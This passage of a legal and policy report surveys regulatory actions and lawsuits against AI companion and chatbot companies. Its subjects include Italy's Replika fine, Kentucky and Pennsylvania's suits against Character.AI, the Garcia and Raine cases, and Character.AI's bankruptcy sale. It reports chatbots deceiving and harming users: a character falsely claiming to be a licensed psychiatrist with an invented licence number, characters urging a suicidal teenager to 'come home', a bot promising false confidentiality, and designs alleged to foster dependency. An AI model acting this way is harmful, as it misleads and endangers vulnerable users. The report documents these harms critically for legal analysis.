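Public authorities have pursued the companies that run companion services and, in one case, two founders. None appears to have pursued a user or the author of a character. Of the main actions, only Italy's case against Replika is known to have ended in a finding that a company broke the law. In the others, authorities have made allegations or are still asking questions.

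| Authority and date | Target | Legal basis | Who wrote the personas | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian data protection authority, 2023 and 2025 | Luka (Replika) | EU data protection law | Operator, with choices by the user | Block, then a fine of €5 million |
| Texas attorney general, August 2025 | Meta and Character.AI | Consumer protection law | Users and the companies | Investigation |
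| US Federal Trade Commission, September 2025 | Seven companies | Power to demand information | Varies by service | Study; no known case |
| Kentucky attorney general, January 2026 | Character.AI and its founders | Consumer protection and privacy law | Mostly users | Lawsuit; no known finding |
| Pennsylvania Department of State, May 2026 | Character.AI | Medical licensing law | A user | Lawsuit; no known finding |
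| Eight US states, October 2026 | OpenAI | Mainly consumer protection law | Nobody in particular: the suits concern ChatGPT generally | Lawsuits at an early stage |

### Italy and Replika

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's operator, Luka, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. Replika had no working age check, and tests had shown it giving replies unsuitable for children. The Garante also saw a risk to emotionally fragile adults. EU law requires a legal basis for using personal data, and the Garante reasoned that Luka could not rely on a contract with a child, because children can't validly make one.

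Luka removed the app's erotic role-play the same month, which left many users distraught. The order concerned data and age, and did not require Luka to remove romance for adults. Users may have felt the order's effects mainly through what the company chose to do next.

The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. It found that, as of February 2023, the company had not identified a proper legal basis for processing personal data, had given users an inadequate privacy notice, and had not checked ages although it claimed to exclude minors. The authority also considered Luka's newer age checks deficient. It opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained the model behind Replika.

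Data protection law puts most duties on whoever decides why and how to use personal data. On a commercial service that is the operator, even if the user wrote the whole persona, so the Replika case did not depend on who had chosen a companion's name or traits. The same reasoning applies to a general chatbot. Less than two months after the Replika order, the Garante temporarily blocked ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI did not check users' ages.

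### Inquiries in 2025 and early 2026

According to *AG Chronicles* (2025), a law firm's newsletter, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation of Meta and Character.AI in August 2025 over AI-generated mental-health services that he said misled children. Both companies let users create characters.

Brazil's Attorney General's Office dealt with user-written characters more directly that month. People had used Meta's character-building tool to make chatbots that posed as children and would hold sexual conversations. The office demanded that Meta remove them. Meta could take down all such characters at once, while an author could delete only their own.

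In September the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of an offence. Among other things, it asked how the companies develop and approve characters, make money from engagement, and enforce age limits.

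No enforcement case appears to have come from the study. That isn't unusual, since the FTC took almost four years to publish a report after it sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020. But the agency included OpenAI and Alphabet, which showed that its interest in companionship extended beyond apps sold as companions.

In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, required the operators of Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI to explain how they protected children from sexual conversations and material encouraging self-harm. In early 2026, Britain's Ofcom began investigating whether Novi, which runs an AI character service, kept pornography from children. Both regulators were concerned with harmful content and users' ages, not with whether adults should have AI partners.

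### Kentucky's case against Character.AI

In December 2025, a group of 42 state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies urging them to strengthen their safeguards against sycophantic and delusional replies. A month later, Kentucky sued Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first chatbot-harm suit by a state.

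In his *Complaint* (2026), Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman accuses Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, of marketing a dangerous product as harmless entertainment. He alleges that its chatbots exposed minors to sexual role-play and encouraged self-harm, and that a child could get past the age check with a false birth date. He also alleges that the company used children's emotional disclosures to train its model without their parents' consent.

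In the complaint, Coleman alleges that the company designed its chatbots to form emotional bonds with users, and he objects that a feature still open to minors included romantic stories. But he presents these mainly as harms to children. He says little about adults who fall in love with a character, although the consumer protection law behind his allegations covers them too.

Coleman also sued the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. He alleges that they knew from their work at Google that such chatbots carried risks and released one anyway. As evidence of recklessness, the complaint quotes Shazeer saying that his approach was to "throw something out there and let people use it however they want", though the remark could also describe any open-ended tool, such as a word processor.

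Kentucky is seeking an injunction against the alleged practices, the return of the defendants' gains, and $2,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. If the state won and a court counted a separate violation for each of the thousands of users, the penalties could be large.

In the part of the complaint most relevant to user-built personas, Coleman anticipates a defence under Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. Users write most of Character.AI's character descriptions, so the company might argue that the characters are users' content. Coleman replies that the company designed, trained and filtered the model that writes the conversations. On his account, a manipulative reply is the company's own output, even if a user described the character.

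Coleman also states that the company created many of the characters itself. That may help his case, but the company probably didn't create most of them, given how many users write characters for the site. His better argument doesn't depend on how many the company created, because its model writes every character's replies.

### The character who claimed to be a psychiatrist

Pennsylvania's case is the clearest example of a state holding a company responsible for a character that a user wrote. The state filed it on 1 May 2026 over "Emilie", which the law firm Dechert describes as a user-created character with more than 45,000 interactions by mid-April. According to the state, Emilie claimed to have practised psychiatry for seven years and offered to carry out assessments. When an investigator asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, the character said yes and gave a false licence number.

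In the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the state medical board relies on an unusual legal basis, the Medical Practice Act, which forbids practising medicine without a licence. The board can ask a court to stop unlicensed practice without showing that it injured a particular person. The state therefore does not have to prove that a chatbot caused someone's illness or death, which can be the hardest part of a case about psychological harm.

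Character.AI declined to discuss the lawsuit, but a spokesperson quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* said that its "user-created characters" were fictional and meant for entertainment. The company added that every chat had a prominent disclaimer telling users not to rely on characters for professional advice.

The disclaimer is a reasonable defence when the user knows she is playing a game with a character. It is less convincing when the user asks a factual question about a licence and gets a factual-sounding answer. Gausen and colleagues distinguish between role and identity, and that distinction applies here. A character can play a psychiatrist in a story, but whether anyone holds a Pennsylvania licence is a question about the real world.

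Emilie's author presumably wrote that she was a psychiatrist, but the model probably invented the Pennsylvania licence number in reply to the question. The public record does not settle either point. Character.AI could check the character's definition to see how much of the alleged offence came from the author.

A reporter's later test suggests that the problem extends beyond Emilie and Character.AI. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, describes conversations in which characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi all gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. The reporter used ready-made characters where possible and otherwise typed a description of a doctor. In the latter cases, the service supplied a false credential even though the person asking for medical advice had written the persona.

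Pennsylvania Governor Shapiro's administration announced that it wanted an order to stop "AI companion bots" from posing as licensed professionals. Such an order could affect romances too. If Ana had made Daniel a doctor instead of a boat restorer, a service complying with the order could let him talk about his hospital shifts but would have to stop him from claiming a real licence or diagnosing her.

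### The move to ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and British Columbia, Canada, followed in September. On 14 October eight more states sued the company: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight states coordinated their suits and use the same lawyers, but each filed in its own courts. Including Florida's case, similar claims are before courts in nine states.

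The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. They give examples involving violence, suicide, delusions and dangerous medical advice. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Some of the claims, such as those about AI agents committing computer crimes, have nothing to do with companionship.

The states argue that OpenAI made some models sycophantic and had them imitate human emotion to keep people engaged and build dependency, according to Bernard and Hendrix's summary of the allegations, which does not mention romance. This claim could matter most to someone with a partner on ChatGPT, because a ruling that such a design was unfair would apply to both romantic and non-romantic uses.

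The trials described earlier show that a warm manner can increase attachment, but not that it makes many people dependent. The states would also need evidence about why OpenAI made its design choices. Outside researchers can't obtain that evidence, but internal documents could supply it.

OpenAI can point to its published rules against encouraging emotional reliance. It can also argue that using ordinary words such as "safe" isn't a promise that a chatbot will never produce a harmful reply, and that users remain responsible for how they use it. These arguments have some force against claims about isolated failures, but less if the states can show the company knew of a persistent pattern.

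States could also use OpenAI's published rules against it. If OpenAI tells parents that its version for teenagers will never claim to have feelings for a teenager, and tests show that it does, a state may sue over the promise as a deceptive statement. This risk gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make fewer. A law requiring companies to publish their limits would reduce the incentive to make fewer promises.

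User-written personas matter less in this kind of case than in a suit by one injured person. If Ana sued over Daniel, OpenAI could point to her instructions, including any that told him to disagree less. A state can instead examine how the model behaves across many accounts and what the company told the public. Whether OpenAI misled parents in Arizona, for example, does not depend on what Ana wrote.

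Authorities also haven't waited for the new companion laws before suing. No authority appears to have brought a case under one yet, although California's SB 243 is in force, as is New York's 2025 law, which the state's attorney general can enforce. Older laws against deception cover adults and apply whether or not ChatGPT counts as a companion, but a company learns what they require only after a court rules or the parties settle.

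### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company was losing $8–9 million a month, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026). Families had also sued it over teenagers' deaths and injuries, and it had settled several of those cases.

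The company filed under Chapter 11, which lets a business keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. Such a filing usually pauses private lawsuits. States can generally continue to enforce their consumer laws, but they can't collect a money penalty outside the bankruptcy process. Kentucky could therefore still seek an injunction, although any penalty it won might never be paid in full.

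Disney made the opening bid for part of Character.AI's business, offering $20 million for certain legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The licence covers training and safety code but no user data or finished models, Faisal reports. A year before the bid, Disney had demanded that Character.AI remove Disney characters from the service because some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative, according to Kentucky's complaint.

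On 14 October, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in Character.AI's bankruptcy case, listing concerns about the safety of children and the privacy of intimate chats. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), several states had been investigating the company since a family's 2024 lawsuit over a boy's death, and had identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. The states worried that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors' use.

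Their notice also described a test in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me". The chatbot had no power to bind the company, but Jones (2026) quotes its promise in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* to show what users might have believed about their chats.

The states set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. Judge Brendan Shannon indicated on 30 October that he would overrule their objections to the auction rules, and he approved the rules on 4 November. The next day the company filed a 48-page standard contract for bidders. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of the nine conditions in it. The court could still add protections when approving a sale.

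Smirks and Pangs Acquisition then offered $10 million in cash for the app and agreed to take on some liabilities. Its backers had registered the company in Delaware on 13 November, one day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. The deal depended on a court order allowing users' chats to move without their further consent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*.

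The states, now represented by 42 attorneys general, responded with a stronger objection in late November. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) puts the scale at more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors. The records linked chats about sex, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts to users' profiles and internet addresses. They also included the company's risk scores for users it had flagged.

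The attorneys general objected that the proposed terms would let the buyer resell the data and would not require it to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. The policy had told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The states asked the court to reject the bidder and to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale.

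The judge did not reject the bidder, but he made the company reveal who was behind it. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that it was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. An independent privacy ombudsman had joined the case on 18 November to advise the court on how a sale would affect people's data.

The auction took place on 1 December. Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid that the company valued at more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. If it approves them, the company expects to complete them around 31 December.

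### What the sale would do to characters and chats

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that adult users would keep access to their accounts, characters and chat histories, all of which would pass to the buyer with the platform. Accounts of users under 18 and their associated data would not transfer. The company denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer, saying that Smirks and Pangs intended to keep running the service.

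Excluding minors' accounts gives the states much of what they asked for, but its value depends on whether the company can identify those accounts. If a 15-year-old entered a false birth year and the company's age checks missed her, her account would be treated as an adult's and her chats would go to the buyer. The company also did not say in its announcement whether it would delete the excluded accounts.

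Smirks and Pangs is buying the company's AI models, and Kentucky alleges that the company used minors' disclosures to improve them. Excluding the chats from the sale would not remove anything a model had already learned from them. Jones points to two FTC settlements, with the weight-loss company WW and the photo app Everalbum, that required the companies to destroy models built with improperly obtained data.

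Destroying the models would protect the young people whose chats went into them, but it would also change or end the companions of adults who still use the service. A court may be able to find out first how much of the training data came from minors, since Character.AI told the bidder, according to the states' filings, that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied.

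Adults have conflicting interests in their own chats as well. If Ana had published Daniel on Character.AI and also talked to him there, she might not want an investment firm's new company to hold messages about her evenings. But without those messages, Daniel would have no record of their history. Letting each user choose between transfer, export and deletion would serve both interests, but offering that choice would take time, and a company losing millions of dollars a month doesn't have much time.

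As Daniel's author, Ana would also worry that the buyer, who would take over the service that hosts him, could change the model, the filters or the rules for publishing. She could withdraw him if the buyer kept the existing controls. The several thousand strangers who talk to him could only wait to see what the new owner did. In such a sale, the court hears from bidders, creditors and the states, but nobody represents the authors as a group.

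The buyer, Smirks and Pangs, may also escape much of the old company's liability. In *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company says it wants to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as bankruptcy law allows. That could conflict with Kentucky's complaint, which asks for an injunction that also binds successors. Smirks and Pangs would have to obey consumer protection and companion laws from the day it took over, whatever the court decides about past conduct.

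### Why authorities pursue operators

Every company sued or fined in these cases ran the service that people used. No authority appears to have sued a developer just for renting its model to a companion app. Operators are the practical target because a single order can change millions of conversations and the company has a known address. The hundreds of thousands of people who write characters are harder to pursue because they live in many countries and often use only a screen name.

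The laws also fit operators better than people who write personas. Kentucky's consumer protection law covers conduct in trade or commerce, which describes a subscription service much more clearly than a person who publishes a boyfriend persona for free. EU data protection law exempts purely personal activity. An author like Ana can't see strangers' chats, so she couldn't collect their data.

Users who write characters could still face legal action. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids "any person" to practise medicine without a licence, which might cover someone who wrote a character to give real patients medical advice. Users who write characters that sexualise children could face criminal charges in some countries. But in Emilie's case, the state sued only the company, even though it had an obvious opportunity to pursue the user who had created the character.

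## What have courts decided about who answers for a persona's words?

No US court appears to have held a trial on whether a company must pay for harm that a chatbot's persona caused. In the fullest ruling, from May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of a mother's claims against the company behind Character.AI go ahead. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether the law would then allow the claims. The ruling shows which arguments can survive a first challenge, but the parties settled before a jury heard any evidence, so we don't know whether those arguments would win at trial.

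According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, people who sue over companion chatbots typically combine claims of defective design, failure to warn and negligence. The companies' main defenses are free speech and Section 230, the federal law on content that other people supply. Some of these doctrines depend much more than others on who wrote the character.

### The death of Sewell Setzer

Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate subcommittee about the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, and attached the court's order. Sewell was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters from the series *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. He wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with her and couldn't go a day without her.

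The Daenerys character told him it loved him and asked him to stay faithful. Another character exchanged sexual messages with him. He left his basketball team and spent more time alone, and a therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the Daenerys character what it would say if he came home right then. The character urged him to come, and he died by suicide soon afterwards.

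In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google. Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and let most of the others proceed. She did not decide whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over the founders.

The judge's reasoning didn't depend on who wrote Daenerys, and her order doesn't name an author. The order describes how users create characters and accepts the allegation that these characters "rely primarily on" the company's programming and training data. Sewell also wrote personas for himself, such as "Daenero", but the order describes the influence of such personas on the chatbot's replies as uncertain.

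### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused harm as a result. Florida law normally imposes a duty to prevent a suicide only on someone with custody of the person, such as a hospital, and Garcia conceded that the companies never had physical custody of her son. Conway instead found a duty under a Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who can control that risk, must take care to reduce it. On the facts alleged, releasing the app created such a risk.

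Under this test, control matters more than authorship. If another customer wrote the character, that person may have added to the risk, but the operator still decides who can open an account and how the service handles a suicidal message. If the user wrote it, the operator has the same control but can argue that the user shared the fault. When Ana runs Daniel at home, no company controls the risk.

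Someone like Ana would face an earlier obstacle, because US negligence law compensates purely emotional harm only in limited circumstances. Florida generally requires a physical impact or injury. A user who grieved for a retired companion, or who slept badly because she couldn't stop talking to one, might have no claim even if the company wrote every word of the persona. This is probably one reason the leading suits concern deaths.

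### Defective design

The seller of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care. Depending on the state, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits when a safer design was feasible. But courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products. They have rejected product liability claims over violent video games and the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons.

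Garcia therefore had to base her claims on more than what Daenerys said. She alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave characters human mannerisms, and did not let users exclude indecent content. Conway ruled that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects like these, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She drew on a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver sued over the driver's distracting app. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

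Distinguishing an app's design from its content helps plaintiffs when a customer wrote the character, because a missing age check is still the company's doing. Law professor Goldman argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that this distinction is illusory, since discussing an app's defects requires discussing what the app does. He also argues that a developer's design choices are themselves expression.

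His objection works well against some of the alleged defects. A character's "Uhm" is both a design feature and part of the text, and if Ana had told Daniel to hesitate when he was nervous, it would be partly her text. The objection works less well against a missing age check, which a jury could assess without reading any dialogue. Goldman replied that the Constitution forbids compulsory age checks online, so an app can't be defective for lacking one. The Supreme Court's *Paxton* decision in June 2025 has since weakened that reply, at least for sexual material.

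Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. A component maker can be liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in building it into a product in a way that made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google first built the underlying model and supplied computing services that Character.AI needed to run. Goldman fears that any developer that lets others build on its model could now be strictly liable for the results. But Conway relied on Google's unusually close involvement, so the order is narrower than that. A developer that rents its model to Ana's companion app on standard terms has done much less, although a plaintiff could still argue that the model itself was defective.

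### Failure to warn

A company can also be liable for leaving out a warning that would have prevented the injury. The defendants argued that Garcia had not shown that she monitored her son's technology or usually read warnings. Conway ruled that Garcia didn't have to show this at that stage and only needed to allege that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers.

A failure-to-warn claim fails if the user already knew the risk, so it is harder for people who build their own companions to win one. Ana could hardly say that nobody warned her Daniel was an AI. But a person can know that a character is artificial without knowing that a warm manner tends to increase attachment. When a customer uses a character that someone else wrote, the company also has to consider what that customer would know. The author may have intended a jealous boyfriend when the customer expected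 an amusing one.

Garcia also claimed deception, alleging that many characters insisted they were real people and that Sewell was too immature to understand that Daenerys wasn't. Conway let that claim proceed under Florida's consumer protection law. An adult who wrote the character herself would struggle to make the same claim.

### Free speech

The First Amendment limits the power of courts, as well as legislatures, to penalise speech. The defendants invoked their users' right to receive speech, and Conway agreed that they could. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech. She thought the defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why words that a language model strings together express anything. She cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person still makes an expressive choice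 after handing a decision to an AI.

In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the free-speech group FIRE supported an early appeal by arguing that developers make expressive decisions when they train and fine-tune a model, so the output carries their expression. Goldman thinks that words are obviously speech and that the real question is who is speaking. His argument is stronger on that narrower point. However, calling the output speech wouldn't settle the case, because the Constitution doesn't protect every design decision that surrounds speech.

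The free-speech defence is stronger when the user wrote the persona. Ana made an expressive choice, much as a novelist does, when she invented Daniel, a boat restorer who teases her. A court order restricting the persona would restrict something she wrote and wants to read. But her rights don't obviously excuse a company that ignores a suicidal message.

Garcia and the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had ruled on these points. They did not publish the terms, and the settlement doesn't establish whether the companies were liable. Other judges may follow Conway's order, but it doesn't bind them.

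### Section 230

Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company can therefore be responsible for a reply even when the user is also responsible for it.

Ana typed the greeting for the Daniel she published, and the service shows it to strangers unchanged, so Section 230 would probably protect the service from a claim over the greeting alone. The model writes everything Daniel says after that. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* concludes that Section 230 applies less clearly to such output than to users' posts. An expert quoted in Fortune (2025) goes further, saying that the protection "almost certainly"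 doesn't extend to AI-generated content. Section 230 would not protect Ana from claims over the description and greeting, because she provided them.

The opposing argument is that a model only develops what the user asks for. According to Reason, Goldman has suggested that courts could treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators", a status with no clear precedent. That description suits a companion whose character emerged over months of conversation. But co-creation wouldn't give the company immunity if courts apply the words "in part" as written.

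Conway's order did not address Section 230, and Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still describes its application to generative AI as a question that courts have yet to answer. The nearest rulings concern other uses of algorithms:

| Case | What the company did | Ruling on Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| *Ryan v. X Corp.*, 2024 | Used AI to moderate users' posts | Protected |
| *Forrest v. Meta*, 2024, and *Bouck v. Meta*, 2026 | Used AI tools that may have altered advertisements | Depends on how much Meta contributed, a question of fact |
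| *Anderson v. TikTok*, 2024 | Recommended a dangerous video to a child | Not protected |

The *Anderson* court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own expression. A chatbot company that calls a persona's replies its own protected speech therefore weakens any defense that they are somebody else's content. Goldman notes that the defendants in *Garcia* could avoid saying who the speaker was because they relied on listeners' rights.

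In June 2026 Meta asked a Los Angeles judge to overturn a verdict that it and Google had harmed a young woman's mental health. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports Meta's argument that she was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms. The court denied Meta's post-trial motion, according to Boies Schiller Flexner, and Meta said it expected to win on appeal. A companion company would have more difficulty making Meta's argument, because its own model writes the messages that keep the user coming back.

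### Suits over general chatbots

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents about them. Many people also build romantic partners on ChatGPT, though this case doesn't involve one. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The parents also allege that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm.

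OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), Adam had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, and it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also attributed the harm at least partly to his misuse, arguing that he had broken its terms, which required a parent's consent and banned both use for self-harm and attempts to bypass safeguards.

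The argument about breaking the terms of use is weaker than the one about causation. Breaking a contract doesn't show what caused a death, and a rule against using the chatbot for self-harm suggests that OpenAI expected some people to try.

The Raines' case does not appear to have gone to trial or produced a ruling on liability. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the number of suits had reached about two dozen by July and that lawyers expected 50 or more. Bernard and Hendrix describe four more suits that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed in October.

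The family of Jonathan Gavalas brought the suit closest to a user-built romance. Gavalas, an adult in Florida, died by suicide in 2025 after saying he was in love with Google's Gemini. According to the complaint, as reported by the Miami Herald, he was using Gemini for shopping and travel in August. On 12 August he tried its voice mode and told it, "you're way too real". The next day Google introduced memory of past conversations, and two days after that he paid for a more capable model. The family alleges that Gemini then took on a persona he hadn't asked for and talked to him as if they were a couple.

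The family argues that the user, Gavalas, did not build the persona. They allege that Google designed Gemini to "maximize engagement through emotional dependency" (Jones, 2026, *A new lawsuit claims Gemini assisted in suicide*). Google responded publicly that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to crisis hotlines several times (AI Law Wiki, 2026, *Gavalas v Google LLC*). The chat logs should show who introduced the romance, but they may not settle who built the persona. According to the complaint, Gavalas had also asked about upgrading for "true AI companionship", and Gemini encouraged him. Google could argue that he was requesting a companion, but that would not mean he wrote this persona.

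Other courts have made narrower rulings in 2026. They concern whether a case can continue or what should happen while it is pending, and none establishes that a company must pay.

| Case | What the court decided | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| *Lyons v. OpenAI*, April | A federal suit over a man's suicide need not wait for a state suit over his killing of his mother | Whether ChatGPT contributed to either death |
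| Suit by an alleged stalking victim against OpenAI, April | OpenAI had to keep her ex-boyfriend's account suspended until a hearing in May | Whether OpenAI is liable to her |
| Robby Starbuck's suit against Google, July | Google must defend a defamation claim over false statements by its AI | Whether the statements make Google liable |

The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) covers the *Lyons* ruling, and Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) covers the suspended account. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes Starbuck's suit, which, unlike Garcia's, targets the words themselves. If Daniel told strangers a damaging lie about Ana's real ex-husband, the ex-husband could try the same claim without showing that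 the app was badly designed.

A federal court in Florida is also considering whether OpenAI can be liable for a shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The victim's widow replied in October that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

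### What California's AB 316 rules out

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* traces the idea to cases like that of Air Canada, which unsuccessfully argued that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own mistakes.

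AB 316 doesn't make companies automatically liable. A plaintiff must still prove that the AI caused the harm, and the defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity". The state Senate amended the bill to clarify that last point, according to the California Legislature. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* quotes the state's basic negligence rule, which already made an exception for people who carelessly bring an injury on themselves.

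A company can therefore still blame the user, who is a person, but it can't blame Daniel. If he said something cruel that neither Ana's text nor her messages had invited, the company would have no one else to blame. The law also applies to Ana, who "used" an AI and may have "modified" one. If a stranger sued her over the published Daniel, she couldn't argue in her defense that the model had acted on its own. Adam Raine and Jonathan Gavalas died before AB 316 took effect, so the parties could dispute whether it governs their cases.

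### Can a company say that the user built it?

The defence would most often work by reducing what a company pays. Under comparative fault, a jury gives each party a percentage of the blame. In California, an injured user recovers

R = D · (1 − u)

where D is the total loss and u is the user's share of the fault. If a jury put a $1 million loss down to the user by 30%, she would recover $700,000, and at 60% she would still recover $400,000. Florida uses a similar formula, but a plaintiff who is more than 50% at fault generally recovers nothing. The size of the user's share could therefore decide the whole case there.

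Suppose Ana became severely ill after months with Daniel and sued the company behind the chatbot. The company's best argument is that it sold her a general-purpose assistant, and that she was an adult who asked for a devoted partner, wrote down how he should behave, knew he was a chatbot, and could have deleted him at any time. Making the company pay in full would treat her as if she had made no choices, and might lead companies to refuse romance to everyone.

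Ana's best reply is that she chose the character but not how strongly the model would respond to her. The experiments described earlier support this. The company could also test the model on thousands of simulated users, whereas Ana had only her own conversations. Her share of the fault should be smaller still on the companion app, where the operator secretly told Daniel to keep her talking. A teenager's share should be smaller than an adult's, because courts compare a child's conduct with that of a careful child of the same age.

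A company might instead argue that the romance was misuse. Product makers generally have to guard against misuse they could reasonably foresee, and by 2026 no chatbot company could call romance unforeseeable. OpenAI's rules address emotional reliance and don't ban adult romances. The defence is much stronger against someone who deliberately defeats a safeguard. An expert quoted in Reason finds it hard to justify liability when a company has "implemented reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately circumvents them". A jury would still have to decide whether the safeguards were reasonable, and whether a user who rephrased a request during a crisis was acting deliberately.

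To voluntarily assume a risk, a person must usually have understood the particular danger and accepted it, so starting a relationship with a chatbot is not enough. Californian courts also excuse defendants from protecting people against the inherent risks of an activity, such as collisions in football. A company could argue that heartbreak is an inherent risk of romance, including with software. This argument is persuasive if Ana is sad because Daniel has changed, but not if the model encouraged a suicidal user, since a safer model could offer the romance without that danger.

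If a stranger is harmed by the Daniel that another customer, Ana, wrote and published, the service can't blame the stranger for the character's description, but it could ask the jury to blame Ana. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault, and California does the same for losses such as pain and grief. A jury may assign a share to someone who hasn't been sued. If it assigned 20% to Ana, the service could pay 20% less for those losses, and the stranger might never recover the difference from her.

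The White House has proposed a national framework under which states would not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. Even if Congress adopted that wording, it would do little to protect companies from claims by most users who built a romantic partner, because creating such a persona is lawful.

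## How should responsibility be divided?

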